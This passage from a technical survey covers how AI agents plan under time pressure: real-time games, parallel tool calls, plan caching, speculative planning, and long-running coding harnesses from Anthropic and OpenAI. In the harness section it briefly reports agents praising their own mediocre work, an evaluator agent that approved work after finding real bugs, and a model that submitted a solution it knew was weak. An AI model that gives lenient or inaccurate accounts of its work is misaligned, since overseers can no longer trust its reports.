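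### When the game doesn't wait

A game that pauses while the model thinks can make a slow agent look much better than it is. *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (2025) describes a simple correction for simulated rescue tasks. The harness measures how long the model takes to decide, then advances the simulation by that much time before carrying out the action.

Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, built three games that keep running while the agent thinks, including one where it crosses a road with moving cars. They measured time in tokens written by the model. Their planning agent, which used the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, scored 0.92 when the game advanced once every 32,000 tokens but 0.05 when it advanced every 4,000, because its plans were out of date by the time they were ready. An agent that answered quickly avoided this problem, but its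 score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. The score of an agent that did both in parallel fell less on each test.

The effect is just as large with a recent model playing in real time. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6.1 Sol, which took about 19 seconds to respond, with Jev, a fast model that chooses from a list of possible actions and took about half a second. GPT-6.1 Sol did better in five of the six types of game when the games paused for each response. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.51 points out of 100, and Jev averaged 13.51.

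Even Jev was sometimes too slow. In one game of Snake, it chose to turn left, which was safe when it saw the board. But the response took 824 milliseconds, and the snake moved every 667. The snake had already moved down by the time it turned, so it hit a deadly object.

Pan and colleagues then had GPT-6.1 Sol work between games, studying Jev's failures, trying out corrections in paused games and writing short instructions for Jev. The harness kept new instructions only if they raised the score on a separate set of tasks. After two rounds, Jev's average rose to 24.19. Trying out the corrections seems to have been essential. In a test of a single round, instructions based only on records of failures left the score at 13.08, compared with 19.35 when both models could also try out the corrections.

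The time spent planning adds another term to the earlier calculation. If the world advances by L steps while the agent writes a plan, the plan is L steps old when it arrives. This adds hL to the loss at every step, however often the agent plans. If planning takes too long, the plan is out of date before it is finished, and an agent that responds by planning again may never start moving. *Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World* (2026) points this out for route planning among moving obstacles. On the harder maps, this was a real risk even though planning took only milliseconds.

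Robots that plan with language models are much slower. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) adds two limits to such a robot's controller. The controller has to wait a set number of steps between requests for a plan, and it has to keep each new plan for a minimum time. Repeated failures can override both limits. The controller also removes less useful text from the planner's prompt.

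They tested this on a robot arm with two tasks, picking up fruit and pushing a T-shaped block:

| Task | Controller | Success rate | New plans per attempt | Slowest 5% of planning calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | Plan once | 8% | 0 | none |
| Fruit | No limits | 24% | 3.4 | over 29.4 s |
| Fruit | With limits | 40% | 1.9 | over 22.8 s |
| Block | Plan once | 0% | 0 | none |
| Block | No limits | 12% | 3.8 | over 34.7 s |
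| Block | With limits | 32% | 2.2 | over 26.1 s |

The robot needed to replan, but it did better when it replanned less often. The percentages are consistent with 25 attempts at each task. If so, the limits added four successes on one task and five on the other. The shorter prompts may account for some of that gain. In one simulated navigation test, the robot succeeded 53.3% of the time whether it replanned 4.5 times per run or not at all, so replanning took time without raising the success rate in that test.

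### Learning to decide against the clock

In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on two games, Snake and Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a road. As in Wen and colleagues' games, time passes with each token the model writes, so that it could learn directly how latency hurts its play. The model decides how long to reason before each action, but doesn't write a separate plan.

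The table shows how often three versions succeeded at crossing the road and returning in Frogger, a task they had not practised. The traffic moved once every 400 tokens or, at the fastest setting, once every 50.

| How the agent was trained | Wins, 400 tokens | Wins, 50 tokens | Failures at 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the agent | 49.2% | 0% | 100% hit while thinking |
| Fixed limit on reasoning | 97.2% | 24.2% | 75.8% made a wrong move |
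| Learns when to stop reasoning | 94.6% | 69.3% | 19.0% hit while thinking, 11.7% made a wrong move |

The agent trained in a game that pauses while it thinks made no wrong moves, but at the fastest setting a car always hit it before it could finish thinking. A fixed limit on thinking prevented this, but forced the agent to move before it had worked out where to go. The agent that learned when to stop thinking sometimes moved wrongly and sometimes thought for too long, but it made far fewer mistakes in total.

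On the Snake tasks used in training, at 50 tokens per move, the score rose from 0.02 to 0.55 when the agent practised in a running game. It reached 0.60 when the harness also showed the agent new positions while it was still reasoning, and 0.85 when the game started slowly and sped up during training. Like the agents in Crafter, this one learned much better when training began with something easier than the final task. But trainers can raise the speed gradually only where they control it, which they can't do with traffic on a real road.

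## Cutting the delay: plans run in parallel and plans reused

In the shoe example, the planning agent took longer per attempt but made up for it by succeeding more often. That calculation assumed everything happens in sequence. An agent can also save time by doing several things at once or reusing a plan from an earlier task.

### A plan with its dependencies marked

Many plans contain steps that don't need each other's results. Kim, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling*, built a system called LLMCompiler to run such steps at the same time. It has three parts:

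- The planner, a language model, writes a numbered list of tool calls. If a call needs a result that doesn't exist yet, the planner writes a placeholder, such as "$1" for the result of the first call.
- The dispatcher, an ordinary program, sends off each call as soon as its inputs are ready and replaces the placeholders with the actual results.
- The executor runs all the calls it has received in parallel.

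The placeholders show which calls depend on which, so the list forms a graph. When the calls have finished, a model takes the results and outputs either an answer or a request for a new plan.

One of the paper's test questions is whether Stanford and UCLA, if they merged, would have more Nobel laureates than UC Berkeley. This takes three searches, an addition and a comparison. Each call finishes at

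finish time = the call's own duration + the latest finish time among the calls it needs

and a call that needs no others starts when the plan is ready. The table uses illustrative durations and assumes that the plan takes three seconds to write.

| Call | Needs | Duration | Starts at | Finishes at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search for Stanford | none | 2 s | 3 s | 5 s |
| 2. Search for UCLA | none | 3 s | 3 s | 6 s |
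| 3. Search for Berkeley | none | 4 s | 3 s | 7 s |
| 4. Add Stanford and UCLA | 1 and 2 | 2 s | 6 s | 8 s |
| 5. Compare with Berkeley | 3 and 4 | 2 s | 8 s | 10 s |

Run in sequence, the calls would take 13 seconds. A ReAct agent would also write a thought before each call, which would bring the total to 18 seconds at one second per thought. With the graph, the total is 10 seconds, of which three go to planning and seven to the critical path, the longest chain of dependent calls. Here that chain is the UCLA search, the addition and the comparison. Speeding up the Berkeley search, the slowest call, would save no time because the comparison would still have to wait for the addition.

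LLMCompiler can also start each call as soon as the planner has written the line for it. If each line takes 0.6 seconds to write, the example finishes in 8.2 seconds. On the paper's set of such questions, this cut the average time from 21.7 to 16.7 seconds.

### What LLMCompiler saved

The table compares LLMCompiler with ReAct, using models from 2023. In the first two tests, the ReAct agent had extra instructions not to repeat searches or stop early.

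| Test | Model | Time: ReAct | Time: LLMCompiler | Success: ReAct | Success: LLMCompiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two things | GPT-3.5 | 7.1 s | 4.0 s | 62.5% | 62.0% |
| Recommend a film | GPT-3.5 | 20.5 s | 5.5 s | 72.5% | 77.1% |
| Searches and arithmetic | GPT-4 Turbo | 35.9 s | 16.7 s | 89.1% | 89.4% |
| WebShop | GPT-4 | 19.9 s | 26.7 s | 35.2% | 55.6% |

Most of the time saved on film recommendations seems to come from planning once rather than from running searches in parallel. The task requires looking up eight films, and a search took 0.61 seconds on average, so eight in sequence would take about 4.9 seconds. In parallel, they take as long as the slowest search, which averaged 1.13 seconds. Parallel searches therefore account for less than four of the 15 seconds saved. Most of the rest probably comes from making fewer model calls, since ReAct needs one before every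 search and LLMCompiler needs only one to plan and one to answer.

On WebShop, LLMCompiler was slower than ReAct because it opened all of the roughly ten products that a search returned, while ReAct often bought something after seeing too few. LLMCompiler still took less time per success, at 48 seconds against ReAct's 57.

The method works best when the dependencies are known in advance. Another question is which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The planner can't write the second search until the first has returned her name, so it has to plan twice, and the searches can't run in parallel. LLMCompiler was still somewhat faster than ReAct on questions of this kind (4.7 seconds against 6.4), partly because ReAct sometimes repeated searches.

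### When the graph is slower

Many models can now request several tool calls in one turn, so a ReAct agent no longer has to search for eight films one at a time. *KAIJU* (Guerin and Guerin, 2026) compared a graph agent with a ReAct agent that had this ability, using the same tools and surrounding system for both. The graph agent has three modes, which differ in how often a model checks the results and can change the plan. The table gives the average time for ten queries at each level of difficulty.

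| Queries | ReAct | Graph, check after several calls | Graph, check after each layer | Graph, check after every call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 3.6 s | 3.9 s | 4.6 s | 5.1 s |
| Targeted | 11.3 s | 6.3 s | 14.9 s | 17.8 s |
| Complex | 28.9 s | 9.5 s | 18.9 s | 33.5 s |
| Computational | 43.7 s | 25.2 s | 30.7 s | 45.5 s |

A layer is a group of calls that can run in parallel once the previous layer has finished. The computational queries required the planets' current positions and several stages of arithmetic.

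On simple queries, the graph has almost nothing to run in parallel, so the planning call only adds time. On harder ones, a ReAct agent needs many turns in sequence, and the context grows with each turn. On the computational queries, ReAct averaged 8.6 model calls, while the fastest graph mode averaged 3.8. Dividing the total time by the number of calls gives 5.1 seconds per call for ReAct and 6.6 for the graph, so the graph was faster overall because it made fewer calls.

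Frequent checks can cancel this advantage. The mode that checked after every call was slower than ReAct on all four levels, though it also ran two to four times as many tool operations as the other modes. Checking after each layer was faster than ReAct only on the two harder levels.

The graph modes used GPT-4.1 to plan and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini to check, while ReAct used GPT-4.1 throughout, so some of the time saved may also come from the smaller model. Each query ran only once, so the 0.3-second difference on simple queries could be due to chance. Guerin and Guerin suggest detecting simple queries and skipping the plan for them, but they haven't built this yet.

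### Reusing a finished plan

HiPlan used its library of past successes to write better plans. *Agentic Plan Caching* (Zhang, Wornow and colleagues, 2025) stores whole plans, mainly to avoid the cost of generating them again with a large model.

One task is to find Costco's working capital ratio for 2019, which is its current assets divided by its current liabilities. The large planner, GPT-4o, asks a smaller model for the two figures. That model reads them from Costco's accounts ($23,485 million and $23,237 million), and the planner divides them to get 1.01. A program then removes the planner's lengthy reasoning from the record, and a small model removes the company, the year and the numbers. This leaves a template: get the current assets and current liabilities, then divide the first by the second. The system stores the template under the keyword "working capital ratio".

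When a user later asks for Best Buy's ratio for 2021, a small model reduces the question to the same keyword, and the system finds the template. Another small model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, fills in the new company and year, and the answer is 1.19.

The keywords have to match exactly. Comparing whole questions works less well, because two questions about Costco can look similar but require different plans. Accepting similar keywords (above 60% on a similarity score) raised the share of tasks matched to a template from 46% to 64%, but lowered accuracy from 85.5% to 77%.

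Across the paper's benchmarks, plan caching cut costs by 50.31% on average and kept 96.61% of the accuracy of always using the large planner. The paper also describes its 27.28% cut in latency as an average, but it measured this on only 100 questions about company accounts, 46 of which matched a template. The times in the table come from those 100 questions, the accuracy figures come from a sample of 200, and the last column divides time by accuracy.

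| Planner | Time per question | Accuracy | Time per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always large | 19.6 s | 91.0% | 21.5 s |
| Always small | 10.0 s | 54.0% | 18.6 s |
| Large, with plan cache | 14.2 s | 85.5% | 16.7 s |

The small planner needs a template to do well. With one, it can handle nearly half of the questions without lowering accuracy much.

If no task matches a cached template, extracting keywords and making new templates accounts for only 1.31% of the cost, compared with 1.04% in normal use. But the time overhead is much larger. Each new template takes about four seconds to make, a fifth of the time an average question takes without the cache. In one test, where the cache could hold only one template, only 2% of questions had a match and the run took 2,233 seconds, 14% longer than with no cache.

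Much of this delay is avoidable, since the system could make the template after the user has received the answer. If all this work ran in the background, latency would fall by about 38% instead of 27%. The method would still depend on recurring tasks. It also needs a way to tell whether a plan worked, because a faulty template could spoil every later task with the same keyword.

### Guessing the next steps of a plan

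If the task is new, a fast model can guess the plan while a slower one checks it. *Interactive Speculative Planning* (2024) describes a system that does this and also lets a person step in to correct the plan. The idea comes from computer processors, which start on instructions before it is certain that they will be needed.

Suppose the fast model takes one second to write a step, the slow model takes five, and the plan has three steps. The slow model alone takes 15 seconds. With guessing, both models start on step 1 at the same time. After one second, the fast model has a guess for step 1, so a second copy of the slow model can start on step 2 as if the guess were right. A third copy starts on step 3 a second later. If the first two guesses match the slow model's steps, the plan is ready after seven seconds.

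If the first guess is wrong, the system detects this after five seconds. It keeps the slow model's version of step 1, discards the rest, and continues from the corrected step. The discarded work includes a combined seven seconds that the slow model spent on steps 2 and 3. If the next guess is right, the plan takes 11 seconds. The slow model writes every step of the final plan, so guessing shouldn't make the plan worse.

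*Dynamic Speculative Agent Planning* (Guan, Lan and colleagues, 2025) measured the waste on 312 tasks from the OpenAGI benchmark. It used GPT-4.1-mini as both the fast model, which wrote each step directly, and the slow model, which reasoned first.

| Steps guessed ahead | Time saved | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 34% |
| 4 | 25% | 95% |
| 6 | 26% | 176% |
| Adaptive | 25% | 69% |

Guessing six steps ahead instead of two saved only eight more percentage points of time, but the extra cost rose fivefold. The longest run of correct guesses in a task averaged only 3.5 steps, so most of the work on the fifth and sixth steps was wasted. On travel planning, guessing six steps ahead added 347% to the cost and saved 24% of the time. The baseline for these cost increases already includes running both models once, so the increases would be larger compared with the slow model alone.

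The adaptive version uses a small model to predict how many guesses will be right. This model learns from the system's results as it runs and becomes useful after three to five tasks with GPT-4.1-mini. A user can set the system to guess further ahead when speed matters more than cost.

### Acting on a guess

The agent can also start carrying out the steps it has guessed. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) tested this in chess games between two GPT-5 players. While one player thinks, a faster version of GPT-5 guesses three likely moves, and the other player starts working out a reply to each. In five runs, one of the three guesses was right 54.7% of the time, and the games took 19.5% less time.

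The saving has a limit. If guesses take no time and are right with probability p, the share of time saved over a long task is

p / (1 + p)

Even perfect guesses cut the time only by half, because this version looks just one step ahead. A correct guess lets two steps overlap, and then the agent has to start again. When 54.7% of guesses are correct, the formula gives a saving of 35%, well above the measured saving. Two reasons are that guessing takes time and that a correct guess saves little when the reply is easy to work out.

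In a simulated shop, the fast model correctly predicted 22% to 38% of the tool calls that a customer's next message would require. If a customer seems about to return some shoes, the agent could look up the order while the customer is typing. A guess takes two or three seconds, and Ye and colleagues estimate that typing a message takes about 30. They conclude that the agent could respond without waiting for tools in about a third of turns. But they counted individual calls, and a turn that needs three calls avoids the wait only if all three guesses are right.

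The method assumes that steps are predictable and that the agent can undo a wrong one. Looking up the wrong order does no harm, but issuing a refund for it might. Ye and colleagues would therefore limit early actions to ones the system can reverse or try in a separate copy. This rules out many of the most important steps on a website, such as placing an order or deleting a record.

### Thinking while the last action runs

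A robot has to wait for its own movements, which leaves time to think. Huang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, have the model reason about the next action while the robot carries out the current one. The total time becomes

first thought + Σ max(thought i, action i − 1) + last action

so a four-second action and the six-second thought that follows it take six seconds together instead of ten.

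PACE also sets the thinking budget according to how long the action takes. At 150 tokens a second, a four-second action leaves room for 540 tokens of thinking, after allowing 0.2 seconds for delays and 30 tokens for writing the next action. The budget grows after a failure and shrinks after a success.

The researchers tested PACE on 100 simulated kitchen tasks, such as making a burger, using the small open model Qwen3-8B.

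| Method | Thinking time | Total time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, without extended thinking | 109 s | 216 s | 5% |
| ReAct, unlimited thinking | 1,335 s | 1,450 s | 6% |
| ReAct, up to 512 thinking tokens per step | 298 s | 398 s | 9% |
| PACE | 193 s | 197 s | 10% |

PACE was more than seven times as fast as ReAct with unlimited thinking, but only 9% faster than ReAct without extended thinking. The differences in success rate could easily be due to chance.

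Most of the gain over unlimited thinking comes from the smaller budget. If PACE had thought and acted in sequence, it would have taken about 314 seconds, so the overlap saved 117 of the 1,254 seconds. The paper reports that 66.8% of the thinking took place during actions, but these totals suggest about 61%.

Even that saving may not carry over to a real robot. The simulator returns the result of each action immediately, and the model reads it before it starts thinking about the next one. The researchers then calculate the total time as if the thinking had happened while the action was still running. A real robot would have to guess the result of the action while carrying it out, and think again if the guess was wrong, for example if it dropped the burger on the way to the plate.

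## Coding for hours: Anthropic's sprints and their removal

Most of the tasks described so far took an agent seconds or minutes. An agent that builds a whole application may work for hours, usually without a ready-made test of whether the application is finished. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes a harness that Anthropic developed for this kind of work. One agent writes a specification, a second builds the program in rounds called sprints, and a third tries to use it. When a stronger model came out, Rajasekaran removed the sprints.

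### Starting each session with an empty context

The design builds on a harness from November 2025. Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk by two Anthropic staff, explain how it worked. An "initializer" agent turned a request, such as one for a copy of the chat program Slack, into a list of features, each with a test. One feature might be that a user can send a message in a channel. To test it, the agent sends a message, reloads the page and checks that the message is still there. Each coding session then followed the same routine:

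1. Read the progress file, start the program and check that it runs.
2. Pick one feature that doesn't pass its test yet.
3. Build the feature and try it out in a browser.
4. If it works, save the code and mark the feature as passing.
5. If any features remain, start a new session with an empty context.

The last step is called a context reset. HiAgent replaces old detail with summaries, but a reset discards the whole conversation and leaves the next session with only the files. Anthropic used resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed what the company's staff call "context anxiety". The model began to wrap up its work too early as it neared what it treated as its context limit. Resets fixed this where summarizing the history had not, but they took extra time and tokens, and the files had to contain everything the next session would need.

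Rajasekaran says Claude Opus 4.5 largely lost this habit, so Anthropic dropped the resets and ran the new harness as one long session with automatic summaries. In the talk, Prabaker also says a newer model no longer needed the resets, but places the change one model later, at Opus 4.6.

### A planner that leaves out the details

The new harness has a planner, a generator that writes the code, and an evaluator. The planner expands a prompt of one to four sentences into a full product specification. It is instructed to describe what the product should do and its broad technical design, but not how to program each part.

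Rajasekaran worried that a wrong technical detail in the specification would spread to everything built on it. If the planner for a game-making program chose an animation format that couldn't record the order of the frames, every later feature that used animations would have the same problem. Prabaker and Wilson report that the November harness had this weakness. Its initializer could list hundreds of features, and later sessions had to carry out the initializer's mistaken design decisions.

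Anthropic also instructed the planner to be ambitious and to look for places to add AI features, so it makes the task larger as well as dividing it up.

The generator works in sprints, each covering one feature from the specification. At the end of a sprint, the evaluator clicks through the running program in a browser as a user would, and inspects the server and the database. It grades the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below a fixed threshold, the sprint fails, and the generator receives a report on what went wrong.

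A strict gate like this would have worked badly for SGO's milestones. But a wrong rejection does less damage here, because the generator loses time on an unnecessary repair and can still finish the program.

### Agreeing on what "done" means

A specification without technical detail is hard to test, so the generator and evaluator negotiate a sprint contract before each sprint. The generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator objects if the tests are weak, the scope is too large or an unusual case is missing. They exchange files until they agree, and the generator starts writing code only after that.

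The contracts could be detailed. In a test where the harness built a game maker, the contract for the third sprint had 27 criteria for the level editor alone. The table shows three criteria from that test and the bugs the evaluator found.

| Criterion | What the evaluator found |
|---|---|
| Dragging the rectangle tool fills an area with the selected tile | The tool placed tiles only where the drag started and ended |
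| The user can select and delete the point where a character appears | The Delete key worked only if two variables were set, and clicking on the point set one of them |
| Another program can ask the server to change the order of animation frames | The server read the word "reorder" as a frame number and returned an error |

Prabaker says the unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, missed the last bug. It appeared only when the evaluator used the running program. A contract this specific also helps in fixing bugs, because a broad criterion such as "the level editor works" tends to produce an equally broad complaint.

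Rajasekaran gives only totals for this build, so the cost of negotiating the contracts is unknown.

### Twenty minutes or six hours

To test the harness, Rajasekaran asked for a 2D game maker with a level editor, an image editor, character behaviors and a play mode. Opus 4.5 built it once alone and once with the full harness.

| | Opus 4.5 alone | With the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
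| Cost | $9 | $200 |
| Can the user play the game? | No | Yes |

The solo agent's program looked plausible at first. It had working editors, and the characters appeared on the screen, but they didn't respond to the keyboard because the code connecting them to the running game was broken. In the harness's version, Rajasekaran could move a character and play, although the character overlapped with a platform after landing on it, and one wall was too high to jump over.

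The harness took 18 times as long as the solo agent and cost 22 times as much, partly because it built more. The planner expanded the prompt's four features into 16, spread over ten sprints despite the rule of one feature per sprint. If the solo agent built only the original four, it took five minutes per feature, and the harness took 22.5.

If each 20-minute run of the solo agent produces a playable game with probability s, and somebody checks each result, the agent needs an average of 20/s minutes per success. The harness needs at least 360 minutes, so it is faster only if s is below 20/360, or about 6%. A single failure can't show that s is so low, since it would be common even if the agent succeeded half the time.

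But someone has to start each game and press the keys, which the evaluator does in the harness. Retrying also wouldn't produce the 12 extra features. The article doesn't test the cheaper option of telling the solo agent that the characters didn't move and letting it fix the problem.

### Making the evaluator less lenient

Rajasekaran found that agents asked to grade their own work tended to praise it, even when a person could easily see that it was mediocre. A separate evaluator didn't solve this by itself. In early runs, it found real problems, then reasoned that they weren't serious and approved the work. It also tested only the obvious cases, so it missed subtler bugs.

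Rajasekaran read the evaluator's logs, found places where its judgment differed from his, and changed its prompt to correct them. After several rounds, the grades seemed reasonable. It was much easier to make a separate evaluator skeptical than to make the generator critical of its own work. Prabaker adds that the team tried showing the evaluator the generator's reasoning but decided against it, because the evaluator could pick up the generator's mistaken confidence.

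Even after tuning, the evaluator missed small layout faults and bugs in features that took several clicks to reach. Neither the article nor the talk gives the share of bugs it caught or the share of its reports that were wrong. Developers could measure both by planting known bugs in a program. Without such a test, the main evidence of improvement is that the evaluator came to agree with the person who tuned it, who also judged the finished programs.

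More rounds of evaluation don't always improve the result. In an earlier experiment on web design, the generator revised each page 5 to 15 times in response to the evaluator's scores, and these revisions could take four hours. The scores generally rose before levelling off, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version over the last one.

### Removing the sprints

The first harness was slow and expensive, so Rajasekaran looked for parts to remove. Removing many at once made the results worse and left it unclear which parts mattered. Removing them one at a time worked better. The release of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had described as better at planning and long tasks, was another reason to simplify.

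Anthropic removed the sprints first. The generator then worked through the whole specification without interruption, and the evaluator tested the program only after a full build. Anthropic kept the planner because without it the generator started coding straight away and produced a program with fewer features. It also kept the evaluator, though Rajasekaran judged it unnecessary for work that Opus 4.6 could do reliably alone.

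The test was to build a program for composing, recording and mixing music in a web browser:

| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.7 min | $0.46 |
| First build | 127 min | $71.08 |
| First evaluation | 8.8 min | $3.24 |
| Second build | 62 min | $36.89 |
| Second evaluation | 6.8 min | $3.09 |
| Third build | 10.9 min | $5.88 |
| Third evaluation | 9.6 min | $4.06 |
| Total | 3 h 50 min | $124.70 |

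Planning took about 2% of the time, evaluation 11% and building 87%. The 11% understates how much time checking added, because the second and third builds were responses to the evaluator's reports. Evaluations and repairs together took 98 minutes, or 43% of the total. That time wasn't wasted if the repairs were necessary, but a user deciding whether to add an evaluator should expect to wait for both.

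The repairs seem to have been necessary. After the first build, the program looked impressive, but the user couldn't drag a clip along the timeline, and the instruments had no controls. After the second, the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound. The finished program had a working mixer and timeline, and its built-in agent could put together a short song, though the song was poor. Claude can't hear, so the evaluator could check whether the controls worked but not whether the music was good.

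### Do better models need less decomposition?

Rajasekaran's explanation is that Opus 4.6 could keep a long build coherent by itself, so it no longer needed somebody to divide the work. To test this, one would have to build the same program with both models, with and without sprints. The published runs fill two of the four places in that comparison, with different programs:

| | With sprints | Without sprints |
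|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Game maker: 6 h, $200 | No matching run |
| Opus 4.6 | No matching run | Music program: 3 h 50 min, $124.70 |

The solo game maker doesn't fill the gap in the first row, because it lacked the planner and evaluator as well as the sprints. Each figure also comes from a single run. The music build therefore shows that Opus 4.6 can work for two hours without sprints and produce a mostly functional program, but not that Opus 4.5 would have failed or that sprints would not have helped Opus 4.6. A contract for the timeline might have exposed the immovable clips before the generator went on to other features.

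Properly comparing one model with and without sprints would cost roughly $10,000 to $16,000 at the prices of these two builds. Reliably telling a 50% success rate from an 80% one takes nearly 40 runs of each version.

In a larger comparison of whole harnesses, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Code and Codex against its own simpler harnesses. Claude Code and Codex both prompt the model to keep a to-do list on long tasks. METR measured the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs.

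METR recalculated the horizons from many random resamples of the results. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat a plain ReAct loop in 50.7% of the resamples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Triframe uses one model call to suggest a strategy before every action and others to propose and rate possible actions. Neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling Claude Code's token limit barely changed its result.

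The to-do list and the rest of Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 no clear advantage, although Rajasekaran still used sprints with that model. The findings don't necessarily conflict, because METR's tasks differ from an open-ended request for an application, and neither coding harness had a separate evaluator to test each part. A list may also have done harm in one METR run, where Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, realized at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway instead of trying another approach.

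Comparing whole harnesses can't isolate the effect of the list. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues estimated how much harnesses contribute to agents' scores across a public leaderboard, but found their data too coarse to separate the effects of a harness's parts.

### How far longer horizons reduce the need for checks

Time horizons offer indirect evidence. In the talk, Wilson puts the rise at roughly four to twelve hours with Opus 4.6. These hours measure how long the work takes a person, not how long the agent runs. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that public models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure.

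A simple calculation, not taken from these sources, shows what longer horizons could mean for sprints. Suppose an agent with a horizon of h hours makes mistakes at a constant rate, so it completes a chunk of x hours' work with probability 2^(−x/h). A check after each chunk costs as much as c hours of work and catches every mistake, and the agent then redoes the chunk. Each attempt costs x + c, and the agent needs an average of 2^(x/h) attempts. The cost per hour of finished work is therefore

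(1 + c/x) × 2^(x/h)

With short chunks, too much time goes to checks, and with long ones, too much goes to redoing work. If a check takes ten minutes, the best chunk length is about 54 minutes for a horizon of 4 hours, 97 minutes for 12 hours and 139 minutes for 24 hours.

Better models need less decomposition under these assumptions, but the best chunk length grows only as roughly the square root of the horizon. Repairing a chunk usually takes less time than redoing it, which would favor longer chunks. The music program's two repair builds took 73 minutes together, compared with 127 for the first build.

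ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that the estimate of how fast horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the estimates of how long tasks take people could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In the calculation above, that would multiply or divide the best chunk length by about 1.5.

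### PLANS.md: one file for the whole job

OpenAI took a different approach to multi-hour work in guidance for its model gpt-5-codex, which Aaron Friel, posting as friel-openai, published after the company's 2025 developer conference. A file called PLANS.md tells the agent how to write an "ExecPlan", a single document that it follows and updates throughout the job. *The ExecPlan Pattern* (2026) reports sessions of seven hours from one prompt, and one of 25 hours with a four-file version, in which the agent wrote about 30,000 lines of code. Session length doesn't measure success, though, and these examples have no matching runs without a plan.

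*Codex Execution Plans (ExecPlans)*, a copy of the guidance, requires a plan for any task that should take more than about an hour and makes it optional for small fixes. After each milestone, the agent starts the next one without asking the user what to do.

The agent has to keep the plan's sections on progress, surprises, decisions and outcomes current. According to a reconstruction on OpenAI's forum, *Plans.md file mentioned in the Shipping with Codex talk at Dev Day*, an agent with no memory of the work, or a human novice, should be able to finish the job from the plan alone. Such a plan could also serve as the handoff after a context reset.

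An ExecPlan contains the file paths, commands and definitions that Anthropic's planner deliberately leaves out. Including them makes sense if the agent writing the ExecPlan is changing existing code, because it can read that code before it plans. Anthropic's planner specifies a program that doesn't exist yet, so it would have to guess at technical details. The agent also revises its ExecPlan as it learns more, so it can correct mistakes in the plan.

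OpenAI's *Modernizing your Codebase with Codex* (2025) applies the method to an investment system written in COBOL, an old programming language. The agent starts with one small part, the daily reports. It documents how the old code works, designs a replacement and writes a test that runs both versions on the same data and compares their outputs. Passing this test is a much more reliable milestone than an evaluator's opinion, because the old program supplies the right answers.

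The example also shows that an agent could accurately tick off every item on its checklist and still be far from a working replacement. All four items in the sample progress section are ticked, but they refer to drafts and documentation. The new code can't yet run as a complete program, and the test contains placeholders where the comparisons should be.

In practice, people may not keep such plans up to date. For *Agent Plans and the Task Artifact Gap* (2026), Abubakar and colleagues searched 36,710 code repositories for plan files and analyzed 85. Most appeared in a single commit, meaning nobody committed a revision. An agent may still have changed a plan while working and saved only the last version.

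### Plans and to-do lists in late 2026

Claude Code has gradually stopped using to-do lists to keep the model on task. Early versions reminded Claude of its goal every five turns, as *Lessons from Building Claude Code* (2026) explains. Later models didn't need the reminders, and being reminded led them to follow the list when they should have changed it. Anthropic replaced the list with task tools that let several agents share work and record which tasks depend on others.

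By late 2026, even those tools were off by default for the newest models. According to Anthropic's current documentation, newer models keep track of multi-step work without a written list. Claude Code supplies the tools automatically only for Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models. Developers can turn them on for other models, but Anthropic recommends this only for applications that record the agent's progress or show it to a user.

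Opus 4.6 is on the list of models that still get these tools, although Rajasekaran had already removed the sprints for it, so models don't seem to stop needing outside structure all at once. A model may be able to build a large program without sprints and still benefit from a list of what remains. Alternatively, Anthropic may have been slower to change a product that many people use.

Anthropic has removed other instructions too. In July, Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar told Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, that the system prompt for the newest models had shrunk by 80%. Older models kept the full version. One instruction had required Claude to verify every change to a program's interface, which wasted time when the user only wanted to correct a word. Wu said the team tests prompt changes on a large set of internal and external evaluations but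 is not completely confident in the outcome. Those tests could provide the controlled evidence that the sprint experiment lacks, but the interview includes no results from them.

OpenAI's advice to users has kept more of the planning. In May 2026 the company made Goal Mode a standard feature of Codex. According to Kim's *Codex Goal Mode*, the feature lets users set an objective that may take hours and define the condition for success. OpenAI's June guide, *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* (2026), still recommends breaking ambitious goals into steps that somebody can verify.

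Claude Code also has a plan mode, in which the agent can study the code and propose changes before making any. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, September 2026) reported that this mode now only blocks edits, and that Claude Code starts in auto mode by default, so the user doesn't have to approve each action.

*Plan mode is dead* (Nadeem, 2026) explains the change from the point of view of a developer who built a coding app around planning and considers its approach a failure. Nadeem argues that better models rarely need a plan to give them precise instructions. People still need to understand what the agents are building, perhaps more than before, but Nadeem doubts that reading plans is a practical way to do so when one person runs many agents at once.
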